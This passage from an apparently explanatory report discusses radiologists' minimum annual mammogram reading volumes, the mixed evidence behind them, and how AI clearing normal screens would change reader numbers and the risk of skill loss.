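A programme also needs radiologists who read often enough to review well, and official standards for reading volume differ widely. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* gives minimums of 960 readings every two years in the United States, 2,000 a year in Australia and 5,000 a year in European countries. *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* cites a European guideline range of 3,500 to 11,000 a year and a Norwegian study in which radiologists performed best between 4,000 and 10,000.

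The evidence for these numbers is mixed, with some studies linking higher volume to better detection and others finding no relationship. *Film-reading workload in the West Midlands* (Rogers, Bradley and colleagues, 2012) compared 47 English readers over three years and found no difference in cancers detected or missed between volume groups, including the group that averaged fewer than 5,000 readings a year. With only 47 readers, however, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

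If the minimum is 5,000 readings per reader a year, a programme that double-reads 100,000 examinations a year has enough work for 40 readers. If AI clears 65,000 of them, double-reading the rest would occupy only 14 readers, and re-reading a tenth of the cleared cases would raise that to 15. A large programme could manage with fewer readers. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would have only 3,500 readings left, too few to keep even one radiologist at the minimum, so its radiologists would also have to read for other clinics.

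None of these standards shows how many normal mammograms a radiologist must read to keep judging AI-cleared cases well. If AI removes most of the normal ones, a radiologist could meet the minimum with a very different mix of cases. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to worry about lost skill, but it does not show how much unaided work would prevent that loss. A programme could find out by adding mammograms with known cancers to its radiologists' caseloads before AI begins clearing cases and at regular intervals afterwards.
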